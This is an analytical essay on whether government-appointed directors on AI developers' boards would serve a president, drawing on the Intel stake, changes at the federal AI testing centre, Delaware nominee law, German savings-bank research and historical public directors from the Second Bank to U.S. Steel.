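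The notes are one side's record of a call, and the Commerce Department did not comment on them to WIRED. Intel's lawyers say that some negotiation took place, and that the deal released the remaining grants at once and gave the government an interest in Intel's success. The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute calling it "just straight-up coercion".

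The agreement gave the Commerce Department 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 a share in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* explains that Intel issued about 275 million of the shares when the deal closed and set the rest aside to release as it receives the Secure Enclave money.

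Before the deal, Lutnick said the government would hold non-voting shares and had no intention of meddling (Fortune, 2025). The final shares do carry votes, but the Commerce Department promised to vote for every nomination and proposal that Intel's board supports and against any that it doesn't, with limited exceptions (clause quoted in Paisner, 2026, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*). Kasanmascheff says the exceptions include votes that could endanger the funding agreement or Intel's relationship with Washington.

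This commitment protects the directors from other shareholders and leaves the public without a vote of its own on most questions. If the government votes its full 9.9% with the board and everyone else votes too, shareholders who oppose the board need about 55.5% of the remaining votes to win a majority. Richard Paisner, the shareholder who brought the case, argues that the directors benefited personally from this protection and so had a conflict of interest when they approved the deal.

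The government also received a warrant, which is the right to buy about 240.5 million more shares at a fixed price of $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years. If the shares were trading at $40, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth twice that, at the other shareholders' expense. The warrant therefore influences one of the largest strategic decisions Intel's directors could face. It gives them a strong reason to keep the factories, even if no government-appointed director argues for it.

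Paisner's main claim is that the deal was illegal because neither the CHIPS Act nor any other law authorised the government to take the shares. When Intel announced the deal, it warned investors that a court or another branch of government could later find the transactions void. Paisner also alleges that Intel's law firm, Skadden, had a conflict of interest because it had promised $100 million of free legal work to causes that the administration supported. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

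Evidence that the government has used its stake to direct Intel since then is weaker. When Tan was preparing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, he called Lutnick first. According to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026), the government chose not to buy shares, but Lutnick approved of the sale. Chief executives often consult their largest shareholder before a sale that will dilute its holding, so the call doesn't prove that Lutnick could have stopped the sale. The president had also tried to remove Tan a year earlier, which would give Tan a reason to keep the government happy even if it held no shares.

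### The federal testing centre

Officials can also learn about unreleased models without appointing a director. In January 2024 the Biden administration began requiring developers to report safety test results for the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key data* (2024) notes that the requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some control over industry. The Commerce Department would not name the companies that had to comply. Trump revoked Biden's AI directives soon after he returned to office in 2025.

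Since then the main source of such information has been a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, which evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. Originally called the AI Safety Institute, it has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its recent history is evidence of what can happen to a body that is formally separate from the White House.

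In April 2026 the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his start. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order. The White House had also made the centre remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

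The centre's reporting line changed next. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two former government officials who said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions.

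Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might now change or soften its findings for political reasons. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs with a budget of $10 million a year. A White House official gave The Information a more ordinary explanation, poor coordination with the Commerce Department. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but outsiders would find this difficult to check because the assessments are no longer public.

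The centre is only a partial guide to how public directors would fare, because it sits inside a department that answers to the president, and its staff have never had fixed terms or a legal right to refuse his instructions. A director with both would be harder to redirect. But officials brought the centre closer to the White House without amending any law, by replacing its leader, stopping its publications and asking the staff to report to someone else. They could also ask a public director for informal reports without a change in the law, and a director hoping for another government job might agree.

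### Comparing a seat with the existing powers

The table compares a single public director with the powers that the executive used in these cases.

| | Existing powers | A public director |
|---|---|---|
| Early information | Test results and whatever the company agrees to share | Board papers on products, plans and disagreements |
| Speed | A threat or an export order can work within days | Has to wait for a meeting or persuade managers |
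| Written record | Orders and contracts leave documents, but phone calls may not | Minutes record votes, but rarely private conversations |
| Publicity | Customers notice a missing model or a late launch | Board business is usually confidential |
| Court review | Companies can challenge orders, but informal requests are harder to contest | Shareholders can sue, but courts defer to most board decisions |
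| Reach into internal decisions | Strong over release and access, weaker over training and written rules | Can raise any of these, but needs other people's agreement |

The executive's existing powers work faster than a board seat. No director could have taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, as the export controls did. A director who proposed it would have had to persuade board members who knew what it would cost the company.

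It is less clear whether pressure through a board seat would leave fewer written records than pressure through existing channels. The public knows about Shapiro's warning because Intel staff took notes and Delaware law lets shareholders inspect a company's internal documents for a proper purpose. Paisner asked for the documents in November 2025. Intel refused at first, but he had obtained some by March 2026, when he filed his complaint. The public version of the complaint hid much of their contents, and WIRED published its report fifteen months after the call. A director's private conversation with the chief executive might leave no notes for a shareholder to find, but a formal proposal to the board would leave a clearer record than a phone call from the president.

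A board seat may add most to the executive's power by making its influence harder to challenge in court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A campaign group that lost access to a model after the White House threatened the developer might therefore have a claim. If the group lost access because the board adopted a new customer policy at a government-appointed director's suggestion, it would struggle to show coercion.

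A board seat probably would not make the company part of the government. The Supreme Court held in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) that the First Amendment binds Amtrak because the government created it by a special law, for public purposes, and kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. A private developer with one or two government-appointed directors would not meet that test. Those directors could influence whom the company served, while the company kept a private firm's freedom to turn customers away.

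### How much difference a seat would make

There is a strong case that a seat adds little to the executive's power over decisions about release and access. The executive obtained a delay, a shutdown and a say over customer lists in a single summer. It can also apply pressure through export licences. Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences, though Nvidia's lawyers say the company only confirmed it would follow federal rules. Trump also joined Nvidia's board in its discussions about Jensen Huang without holding a seat or any shares. A president with this much leverage can call the chief executive directly instead of finding a director willing to risk a lawsuit.

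The executive can apply outside pressure only over what officials know about. They knew that GPT-5.6 was coming and that Mythos could help attackers. They would be much less likely to know that a team was rewriting the rules on how a model discusses the president. A director could ask about this months before release, when changes are easier to make and fewer people would notice them. The director would also stay on the board after the crisis that justified an export order had passed.

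A board seat could also make the executive's existing powers more effective. A director who learned that a developer badly needed a particular federal contract could tell the White House which threat would work best. That would breach confidentiality, but the company might never discover the source. The possibility of another export order would also give the other directors one more reason to defer to the president's appointee.

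A board seat would therefore be most useful to a president who wants to influence training or the model's written rules without attracting attention. It would add least for one who wants to stop a release and doesn't mind a public fight. If courts rule for Anthropic over the supply-chain designation and for Paisner over the Intel shares, threats and improvised deals will become riskier for the executive, and a board seat created by statute would be one of the safer ways left to influence a developer.

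## Whether appointed directors act for those who appoint them

A president who wanted to influence a model's training quietly would need a director willing to help. This is the first of the five premises and the one with the most evidence. Courts have ruled on what directors owe the investors who put them on a board, economists have measured what happens when politicians sit on bank boards, and governments have appointed directors to private companies since the early nineteenth century. The law generally tells these appointees to serve the company, but their behaviour has varied widely.

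### What the law expects of a nominee

Lawyers use "nominee" or "designee" for a director selected by one shareholder. In Delaware, that shareholder has no special claim on the director's loyalty. Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014), a judge and a corporate lawyer in the state, write that a director may not "defer to the wishes of a subset of the stockholder base". According to the law firm Weil's *Representing a Portfolio Company*, a director owes the same duties when a contract gives one shareholder the right to fill the seat.

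A contract may not protect a nominee who uses the seat against the company. Porsche owned 5% of Zync, had a director on its board, and held a contractual right to veto new financing. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein report in *Chancery Finds Potential Liability for Blocking Company Financings Despite Contractual Veto Rights* that in May 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss claims that Porsche and its director had wrongly blocked money the company badly needed. The ruling came before any trial, and the claims were still unproven. Still, a government-appointed director who blocked an AI developer's fundraising to please the president could face a similar suit. The federal government is much harder to sue than Porsche, so the director might be the only defendant.

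Delaware law gives nominees more freedom to share information with their sponsors. Ira Weiss, one of three directors of FairXchange, represented two investment funds and wanted to look for alternatives to Coinbase's takeover offer. The other two directors allegedly excluded him from the negotiations and had him removed. When the funds later sued over the price, FairXchange tried to withhold its lawyers' communications from the time Weiss was on the board. Laster, who heard the case, ruled for the funds in 2023. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Court Rules Director and Funds He Represented Were Joint Clients* (2023) quotes him as saying that a director who represents an investor comes with "an implicit expectation" of sharing information with it.

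A year later the same court set a limit. Carl Icahn's investment funds owned less than 2% of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, and campaigned for three board seats. One of their candidates, who worked for another Icahn company, won a seat and passed confidential documents to the funds. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* says the funds used the documents to prepare a lawsuit against current and former Illumina directors. The court held that the director had no right to share them. Faegre Drinker's *Closing the Circle* (2024) says the case differed from FairXchange because the Icahn funds had nominated the director but did not control his appointment, which required the votes of other shareholders. Torys' *Circle of confidentiality* (2024) treats the ruling as clarifying when nominees may share information, since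 Delaware still allows it in some cases.

A duty of confidentiality would normally stop a public director from giving the White House a release date, but these rulings make that less certain. If the government nominated a candidate and shareholders held a genuine vote, the director would be in much the same position as Icahn's director. If a statute, contract or golden share let the government fill the seat alone, the government could argue that it was entitled to see what its director saw. But both cases were about investment funds in litigation, and a court might well treat a president differently. The court would also have to decide who counts as the sponsor. If the Commerce Department held the shares, for example, the president's campaign advisers would not obviously be entitled to read the board papers.

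A company can protect its confidential information by agreeing in advance what directors may share outside the board, or by openly forming a committee that excludes the government-appointed director. Weil warns that the other directors can't simply stop sending board papers to a director who disagrees with them. An advance agreement would therefore be especially useful to an AI developer, whose board papers may describe security flaws as well as commercial plans.

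California courts have been stricter than Delaware's. In *Coley v. Eskaton* (2020), a court held that directors of a homeowners' association who also worked for the property developer had breached their duties by giving the developer the association's privileged legal communications. Allen Matkins' *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart* suggests that California may let fewer people into a company's "circle of confidentiality" than Delaware does. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California but are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's more permissive rules would normally govern their directors. Congress could replace these duties by statute, as the Sanders bill would partly do.

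Information could spread further if the government had directors at several developers. American Action Forum's *AI*, an advocacy piece from a think tank that opposes government stakes, points out that these directors would be different people but all represent the federal government. The Clayton Act, an antitrust law, bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. Two appointees could comply and still report to the same official, who would then know both companies' plans.

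### Politicians on German savings-bank boards

Some German mayors sit on the supervisory board of their local savings bank and others do not, so researchers can compare their election results. Counties and municipalities own nearly all of these banks, called Sparkassen. The board decides how to use profits, which branches to open or close and which local causes receive donations. A credit committee, on which the board's chair sits by default, approves the largest loans.

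*Do Public Banks Give Politicians an Electoral Advantage?* (Markgraf and Rosas 2016) examines 2,007 mayoral elections in 831 municipalities in three German states. It covers full-time mayors from the two main parties, about a quarter of whom had a seat on a savings-bank board. The mayor's party kept the office in 70% of the elections. After allowing for differences such as the size of the municipality and the previous margin of victory, a board seat added 6.2 to 7.7 percentage points to the party's chance of keeping the office. The lowest of these estimates has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 11 points, so the effect could be quite small.

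Mayors did not get board seats at random. A popular, well-connected mayor may be more likely both to get a seat and to win the next election, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure. When Markgraf and Rosas reweighted the two groups of mayors to make them more alike, the estimate fell to 4.7 points and was significant only at the 10% level. Their later, larger study, *On Board with Banks* (2019), covers 3,214 elections and 182 banks and again finds an advantage, concentrated among conservative mayors. It also finds that banks with mayors on their boards donated more in those mayors' municipalities and closed fewer branches there, which is preliminary evidence of how the advantage arises.

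These studies suggest that a board seat can help an incumbent win votes. But because the politician and the director are the same person in each case, the studies can't show whether an appointee would use the seat to help someone else. A president would have to rely on a director with a separate career, reputation and legal liability.

*Electoral Cycles in Bank Lending Explained*, which covers 294 German savings banks between 2006 and 2016, comes closer to isolating the effect of board seats. Since all were savings banks of the same kind, public ownership alone could not explain why only some changed their lending before county elections. The banks most likely to do so had a politician as chair, a high share of politicians on the board, or many board members from the same party. Most of the effect came from banks chaired by conservative county politicians. An AI developer's board might likewise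 be more open to political influence if its public directors came from one party and one of them was chair than if the same number came from different parties and none was chair.

Politicians who do not sit on a board may still influence who runs it. *Backscratching in Banks* (Markgraf, 2020) found strong evidence that changes of chair at 90 Spanish savings banks between 1985 and 2010 followed the electoral cycle. This case is closer to that of a president who appoints directors, although the timing of an appointment doesn't show what the new chair did afterwards.

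The German results may not apply widely even among banks. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, found almost no politicians on bank boards in other EU countries, except at public development banks. A savings bank can also do a mayor unusually convenient favours, such as funding the football club or keeping a branch open. An AI developer might choose where to build a data centre or give local schools free access, but it would take many such favours to influence a national election. The more worrying favours a developer could do, such as changing how its model discusses the president, have no equivalent in the German data.

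### State ownership and personal ties

Research on state-owned banks is often cited as evidence about political control, but it usually measures ownership, not who sits on the board. Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, followed the largest banks in 36 countries from 1994 to 2000. He counted a bank as government-owned if the government controlled at least 20% of it. He then compared how government-owned and private banks changed their lending in years when a national election decided who would govern. Comparing changes removes the effect of permanent differences between the two groups, such as the lower profits of state banks.

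In the 19 emerging markets, government-owned banks increased their lending in election years relative to private banks by about 11% of their total loans, or 5.5% of their assets in the underlying regression. Lending growth fell by 3.1% of assets at private banks and rose by 2.4% at government-owned banks, so more than half of the gap came from the fall at private banks. Political pressure on state banks may explain their increase, but it isn't the obvious explanation for the private banks' decline.

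The result held when Dinç controlled for economic conditions, but lost statistical significance in two of the alternative samples. He found no effect in the 17 developed economies. One of several possible reasons he suggests is that many state banks in those countries belong to local governments, which care more about local elections. The United States is not in the main sample, because none of its ten largest banks was government-owned. The study therefore gives little direct support for expecting the same behaviour from an American government with a stake in OpenAI, and none for expecting it from a single public director.

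A chief executive may help politicians even if the state owns no stake in the company and appoints none of its directors. *The Cost of Political Connections* (Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues, 2018) uses data on individual French plants from 1987 to 2002 to compare companies whose chief executives had once advised a government minister with other companies. In election years, the connected companies created more jobs, opened more plants and closed fewer. Schoar, a co-author, adds in a 2018 summary of the same title that the differences were largest in cities with close elections.

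These favours seem to have reduced the companies' profits. *The Cost of Political Connections*, published in the Review of Finance, reports that return on assets was 1–2% lower at connected companies than at unconnected ones, and that it fell by 2.2% more when a connected chief executive replaced an unconnected one than when one unconnected chief executive followed another. The connected companies received no more subsidies or tax breaks in return. Some of them may have had worse prospects to begin with, since companies don't choose their chief executives at random either.

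Schoar's explanation is that the chief executives were spending their companies' money to improve their own standing among the political elite. They also helped politicians from other parties, and gave more help to mayors with more political clout. This may be the best evidence that people do favours for politicians without being ordered to, and a public director who hopes for another government post would have a similar motive. But a single director, unlike a chief executive, can't decide to keep a plant open. The chief executives' willingness to help across party lines is slightly reassuring, because it suggests they were more interested in whoever held power than loyal to one leader.

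French politicians have influenced lending by private banks without any formal connection to them. Delatte, Matray and Pinardon-Touati (2021), in *Private Credit under Political Influence*, found that credit to private companies rose by 9–14% in the year a powerful incumbent faced a contested election. Banks that lent more then gained a larger share of profitable lending to local public bodies. The politicians had this influence because they controlled business the banks wanted. An AI developer that depends on federal contracts would be open to the same kind of exchange, whether or not it had a government-appointed director.

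### Seven companies with public directors

Governments have rarely tried the arrangement that American politicians now propose, so statistical studies can't cover it. The table lists seven companies where a government has held board seats or has had the right to fill them.

| Company | Public seats | Who fills them | The government's other leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Bank of the United States, 1816–1836 | 5 of 25 | President, with Senate approval | A fifth of the shares; federal deposits |
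| Union Pacific Railroad, from 1864 | 5 of 20 | President | Land grants and federal loans |
| Comsat, from 1962 | 3 of 15 | President, with Senate approval | Regulation and foreign policy |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from 2008 | Potentially all | Their federal regulator | Full legal control |
| A ByteDance subsidiary, from 2021 | 1 of 3 | State-backed investors | Licences and censorship rules |
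| U.S. Steel, from 2025 | 1 | President | Veto over some decisions |

The president appointed between a fifth and a quarter of the directors at the Second Bank, Union Pacific and Comsat. The share of seats therefore can't explain why President Andrew Jackson got so much more from his appointees than later presidents did from theirs.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, came close to failure in 2008. The government put them into conservatorship, a form of legal control intended to keep them running. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, became conservator and took over the powers of their shareholders, directors and officers. Fannie Mae says in its annual reports that its directors owe fiduciary duties only to the conservator, so a director who follows the regulator's wishes is doing what the law requires.

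Bill Pulte became head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency in March 2025. Within days he removed more than a dozen directors from the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and made himself chairman of both. A single official, whom the president could dismiss, then regulated the companies, exercised their shareholders' rights and led their boards.

In January 2026, an election year for Congress, Trump announced that he was instructing his "representatives" to buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds to lower the cost of home loans. Pulte said Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would do it. This is clear evidence that a board under such complete control will act on a president's wishes, but weaker evidence that the purpose was political. Although cheaper mortgages help an incumbent before an election, Trump gave the order in public, and most governments would be happy to defend the aim.

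Pulte's use of information has been more troubling. In 2025 he sent the Justice Department allegations of mortgage fraud against several people in conflict with Trump, including Letitia James, New York's attorney general, and Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. Both denied wrongdoing. Trump cited the allegations when he tried to dismiss Cook. Pulte defended the referrals as ordinary enforcement, but critics asked whether he had used his position to search for records on the president's opponents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, opened an inquiry.

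No proposal for AI developers goes this far, and a minority of public directors with ordinary fiduciary duties would be in a much weaker position than Pulte. The case applies mainly if the government took over a failing or dangerous developer in an emergency. The new managers would then control a company that holds millions of people's conversations with its models, and those conversations may reveal far more about a political opponent than a mortgage application does.

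### U.S. Steel and ByteDance

The Trump administration obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the government appoint one independent director and, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), veto plant shutdowns and certain other decisions. Under the company's charter, Trump or a person he designates exercises these rights while he is president, and they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments when he leaves office.

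The best-known use of the golden share so far involved the veto rather than the board seat. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its Granite City, Illinois, plant. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly told the company's chief executive that the administration would use its powers to prevent this, and the company reversed its decision. The workers probably welcomed the result, and many governments would defend the aim of saving jobs. But the company gave way before anyone formally used the veto, so the public learned about the disagreement mainly from the press.

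A share like the one in U.S. Steel could require an AI developer to get the president's consent before it released a model, withdrew one or moved its computing abroad. A veto would do little to change how the company trains a model, because training involves thousands of decisions that don't need anyone's consent. The appointed director could ask about those decisions and warn the president when a decision subject to the veto was coming. A seat and a veto would therefore be more powerful together than the U.S. Steel case suggests.

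China has used a much smaller investment to get a director into a company that decides what hundreds of millions of people see. In 2021 an investor backed by Chinese state bodies took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The subsidiary holds licences for some of ByteDance's services in China. The investor filled one of its three board seats with Wu Shugang, who had worked for China's internet regulator. The Financial Times later reported that Wu had a say over strategy and senior appointments and could choose the person in charge of checking content. ByteDance said that Chinese rules required the investment and that it did not affect the company's business outside China, including TikTok.

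In an ordinary company, a 1% shareholder could not expect to choose a third of the board. The seat came from an agreement with the state, so proposals that limit the government to a small stake would not by themselves limit its influence. The director's reported role in checking content also resembles writing the rules for a model's behaviour.

The director's effect is difficult to establish. The Chinese government could already tell ByteDance what to remove, punish it for disobeying and withdraw its licences. Chinese courts and newspapers could not stop it, so ByteDance would probably have censored much the same material without Wu. An American developer could sue, and its employees could speak to journalists with less to fear. The ByteDance case shows how a government can design a board seat that covers decisions about content, but it is a poor guide to how successful an American president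 would be.

### Union Pacific and Comsat

Presidential appointees at two American companies reportedly had little influence. Congress chartered the Union Pacific in 1862 to build the eastern part of the first transcontinental railway, and supported it with land and loans. An 1864 law raised the number of directors appointed by the president from two to five, alongside fifteen elected by shareholders. It put at least one government director on every standing committee and required the government directors to inspect the line and answer the interior secretary's questions. The appointees could not own shares in the railway.

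The government directors had strong powers on paper but failed to stop the railway's leading shareholders from profiting at the expense of the railway and its other investors. These shareholders also owned a construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and had the railway pay it far more than the work cost. They offered members of Congress cheap shares in the company, which the government directors also failed to stop. The public learned the details from a newspaper in 1872. One of the government directors, Congressman James Brooks, had arranged for his son-in-law to hold some of the construction company's shares. The House of Representatives censured Brooks in 1873.

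Brooks's case shows that the company, and not only the president, can win over a public director. An AI developer could offer future employment, investment opportunities or entry to an exciting industry. A director who wanted these things might overlook a safety problem that the public had put him on the board to find.

Congress created Comsat in 1962 as a private company to develop satellite communications. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors, telephone and telegraph companies chose six, and other shareholders elected the remaining six. The president's appointees had the same votes as the other directors, but the law gave them no separate duties and no office to report to. President Lyndon Johnson's choices in 1964 included the chairman of General Motors and the head of the country's main labour federation, who already had demanding jobs. The government had easier ways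 to influence Comsat than through these directors, since the Federal Communications Commission regulated the company and the president could supervise its dealings with other countries.

Union Pacific and Comsat are good evidence that an appointee doesn't automatically become the president's agent. They are weaker evidence that a president couldn't make one into an agent, because presidents seem to have made little effort to do so. A railway and a satellite operator could also do less for an incumbent than an advanced AI model might. If presidents use appointees only when a company has something they want, the long periods in which they made little use of them at these two companies are weak evidence about what would happen at an AI developer in an election year.

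### The Second Bank of the United States

In 1833 President Andrew Jackson wanted help from the directors he had appointed to the Second Bank of the United States. The bank, based in Philadelphia, was a mostly private company that held the federal government's deposits and issued much of the country's paper money. Jackson thought it had too much power and had vetoed a renewal of its charter in 1832. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, had supported Jackson's unsuccessful opponent in that year's election. The charter ran until 1836, but Jackson wanted to stop depositing federal money in the bank before then.

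In April 1833 Jackson asked the government directors for information about how the bank was doing business. Four of them, including Henry Gilpin, a Philadelphia lawyer, replied that month and sent a fuller report in August. They described resolutions that had let Biddle spend the bank's money on publications defending it without giving detailed accounts. This spending came to about $80,000 in 1831 and 1832, and some of the material attacked Jackson's policies. The directors also complained that a committee on which they had no seat was making important lending decisions. When they asked the full board for a proper account of the spending, the majority refused and passed a motion of confidence in Biddle.

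Jackson relied heavily on these reports in a statement to his cabinet on 18 September, which he then published. His treasury secretary, William Duane, still refused to move the government's money. Jackson dismissed him, and the next secretary began sending new deposits to state banks, many of which had ties to Jackson's party. In early 1834 the Senate refused to confirm the four directors for another term. Jackson renominated them, but the Senate rejected them again.

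Supporters of the directors could argue that they had done what the public needed. The bank, a company with federal privileges, was using its money, a fifth of which came from the government's investment, to influence politics, and its president wouldn't account for the spending. The treasury secretary had a legal right to see the bank's general accounts but not those of individual customers, so without the directors he might never have learned the details. The directors had first raised the matter with the board, and what they reported about the spending was substantially true. They saw themselves as public officers with a duty to inform the government.

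The bank's supporters regarded the government directors as spies. They held that a director had the same duties whoever had appointed him, and that sending a hostile president private information about the bank was a betrayal. The timing supports their argument, because Jackson had already decided to weaken the bank when he asked for the reports, and he needed reasons that would persuade his cabinet and the public. He also wanted to know about only one side's political spending, and nobody was asking the state banks that later received the deposits how they had helped Jackson's party.

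The directors could have investigated honestly while Jackson used their work for political ends, so motives don't settle the dispute. The test for political ends also gives a mixed result. Jackson published the findings, which let Congress and the newspapers argue about them, and the Senate could refuse to reappoint the directors. But he did not apply the same standard to other banks, and his supporters would hardly have accepted such an inquiry from a president who favoured Biddle. The reports look like oversight, but the transfer of federal money to friendly banks looks much more like a political reward.

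The Second Bank may be the closest case to an AI developer with a minority of public directors. Gilpin and his colleagues were outvoted on the board but still gave the president valuable information, so outvoting public directors would not make them harmless. Developers and their executives also spend money on politics, and a director who exposed secret spending would often be doing a public service. But if the same director reported only on a company that opposed the president, the oversight could be partisan even if the reports were accurate. Sending every report to Congress and the president at the same time would make selective use harder, and the directors could follow the same reporting rules at every developer.

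The comparison has limits. Jackson could hurt the bank badly by moving the government's deposits, whereas a large AI developer has many other customers. The public directors also had little to tell him about the bank that would have helped him stay in power. A director at an AI developer could tell a president about an unreleased model with powerful uses in an election campaign, and the president might prefer to keep that report to himself.

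## Who should choose public directors

Who appoints a public director affects whether that director will act on a president's wishes. The appointer chooses what sort of person holds the seat, and can often offer that person another term or another job. President Jackson had picked the Second Bank's government directors himself, and they wrote the reports he requested. Directors picked by the opposition or a court might have taken longer to answer, or sent a copy to Congress.

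### Seven ways to fill a seat

Someone captures an appointment method by gaining control over a choice that the rules meant to be shared or independent. If the executive alone chooses the directors, it already has control and doesn't need to capture anything. Each of the other methods has a weak point that could allow capture.

| Method | How it works | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|
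| Sole choice by the executive | The president, or an official he can dismiss, fills the seat | The president already controls it |
| Legislative consent | The president nominates and the legislature must agree | The president's party wins the legislature |
| Nominating list | Another body proposes names and the president picks one | Allies join that body, or the president rejects names until a favourite appears |
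| Divided seats | Several authorities fill some seats each | One party wins most of the authorities |
| Election | Shareholders, members or the public vote | One group controls the nominations or the largest block of votes |
| Independent trust | Trustees with no financial stake choose | Founders or officials influence who becomes a trustee |
| Government approval | The company proposes and officials accept or refuse | Officials refuse everyone until the company proposes a friend |

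Bill Pulte's overhaul of the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac boards in 2025 is a recent example of one official choosing directors alone. Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), made himself chairman of both boards and gave his agency's general counsel a seat on each. According to National Mortgage News' *New FHFA chief revamps Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac's boards*, the new Fannie Mae directors also included an engineer who had worked for Elon Musk and a former operating partner at Pulte's investment firm. The Senate had confirmed Pulte by 56 votes to 43 (Bloomberg Government, *Pulte Confirmed to Lead FHFA Amid Questions Over Fannie's Future*, 2025), but it did not vote on the directors he appointed. A law requiring Senate consent for public directors would have to apply to the directors themselves, not only to the official who appoints them.

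### Where consent and party balance fail

Senate consent can check a president's choice of directors. Senators who opposed Jackson twice refused to give his bank directors another term. But the check depends on which party has the majority. A Republican Senate would probably approve most of President Trump's candidates, while a Democratic one might reject many of them.

A supermajority requirement is harder to meet than a simple majority, but one party can still meet it alone. In Hungary, two thirds of parliament must agree on the members of the Media Council, which oversees broadcasters. This would normally force the government to bargain with the opposition. In 2010, however, the governing party, Fidesz, held two thirds of the seats by itself, and its candidates took all five places on the council.

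Dividing the seats has a similar weakness. If the president, the House speaker and the Senate majority leader each chose one public director, a single party would have controlled all three choices after four of the five presidential elections from 2008 to 2024. Letting the minority leaders, or a body that no party controls, choose a director would help. But the Constitution may not let congressional leaders fill the seats directly if public directors count as federal officers.

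Party-balance rules limit how many members may come from one party, but a president can look for a member of the other party who agrees with him, or for a registered independent who owes him their career. Even members who oppose him may achieve little as a minority. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Election of FHLBank directors is partisan affair*, the Democrats challenged every candidate when the regulator of the Federal Home Loan Banks added 25 directors at one session, but the appointments went through.

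### Germany's one-third rule

In 2009 the contract of Nikolaus Brender, editor-in-chief of the German public broadcaster ZDF, came up for renewal. The director general wanted to keep him, but needed nine of the 14 votes on the Administrative Council, one of ZDF's two supervisory bodies. Roland Koch, the conservative premier of Hesse, led the opposition to renewal. The vote was seven to seven, so Brender lost his job. Two state governments later challenged the law on the composition of both bodies.

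The court ruled largely in their favour. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Applications for judicial review filed against the ZDF State Treaty successful* (2014) explains that politicians and others close to the state made up about 44% of the larger Television Council and six of the 14 members of the Administrative Council. Many decisions needed three fifths of the members, so this group could block them on its own in both bodies. The court limited the group's share to one third, and applied the same limit to committees. It also considered the party-aligned "circles of friends" in which members met beforehand, which the law could not easily regulate.

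The court treated people as close to the state, and so counted them towards the third, if they had political power to make decisions or were competing for an office that carries such power. That covers ministers, members of parliament and senior party officials, but not people sent by universities, the judiciary or chambers of commerce.

A cap would be easy to evade if the executive could choose the other two thirds, so the court also barred it from controlling their selection. Associations had been proposing three candidates for each of their seats, and the state premiers made the appointments. The court allowed this to continue only because the premiers had to follow the lists unless they had special legal reasons not to. It rejected a separate group of seats that the premiers had filled as they liked. It also warned that naming particular associations in law tends to give the seats permanently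 to the largest ones, and told legislators to prevent this.

One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought a third was still too much. He wanted the supervisory bodies to be generally free of members of the executive, whom he considered more exposed to political pressure than members of parliament. His point is a good one for AI developers, because a president could fire a cabinet secretary for voting the wrong way on a board, whereas a senator would have a separate career.

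The states complied by passing a new treaty, and the Television Council shrank from 77 members to 60 in 2016, according to Observacom's *Public Media in Germany*, but the circles of friends went on meeting. The ruling rests on the German constitution's protection of broadcasting, and no American court would apply it to a private company. Congress could still copy the rules. They fit AI developers best when a model answers questions about politics, and less well when a board decides whether to build a data centre.

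### What a one-third cap does on a board of nine

On a board of nine, a one-third cap allows three public directors. Four would be 44%, the same share as on the old Television Council. A three-fifths majority rounds up to six votes. The table shows how many other directors the public directors would need to win over if all nine attend and the public directors vote together.

| Public directors | To pass a motion that needs five votes | To pass a motion that needs six | To block a motion that needs six |
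|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A one-third cap on public directors matters most for their power to block decisions. On a nine-member board, four public directors could stop any decision that needs six votes, such as the release of a model under a strict safety rule, and a president could use that power to hold back a company he disliked. Three would need another director to join them. If the company's rules required seven votes, however, three could block a decision alone, so the cap prevents this only if decisions need no more than six votes.

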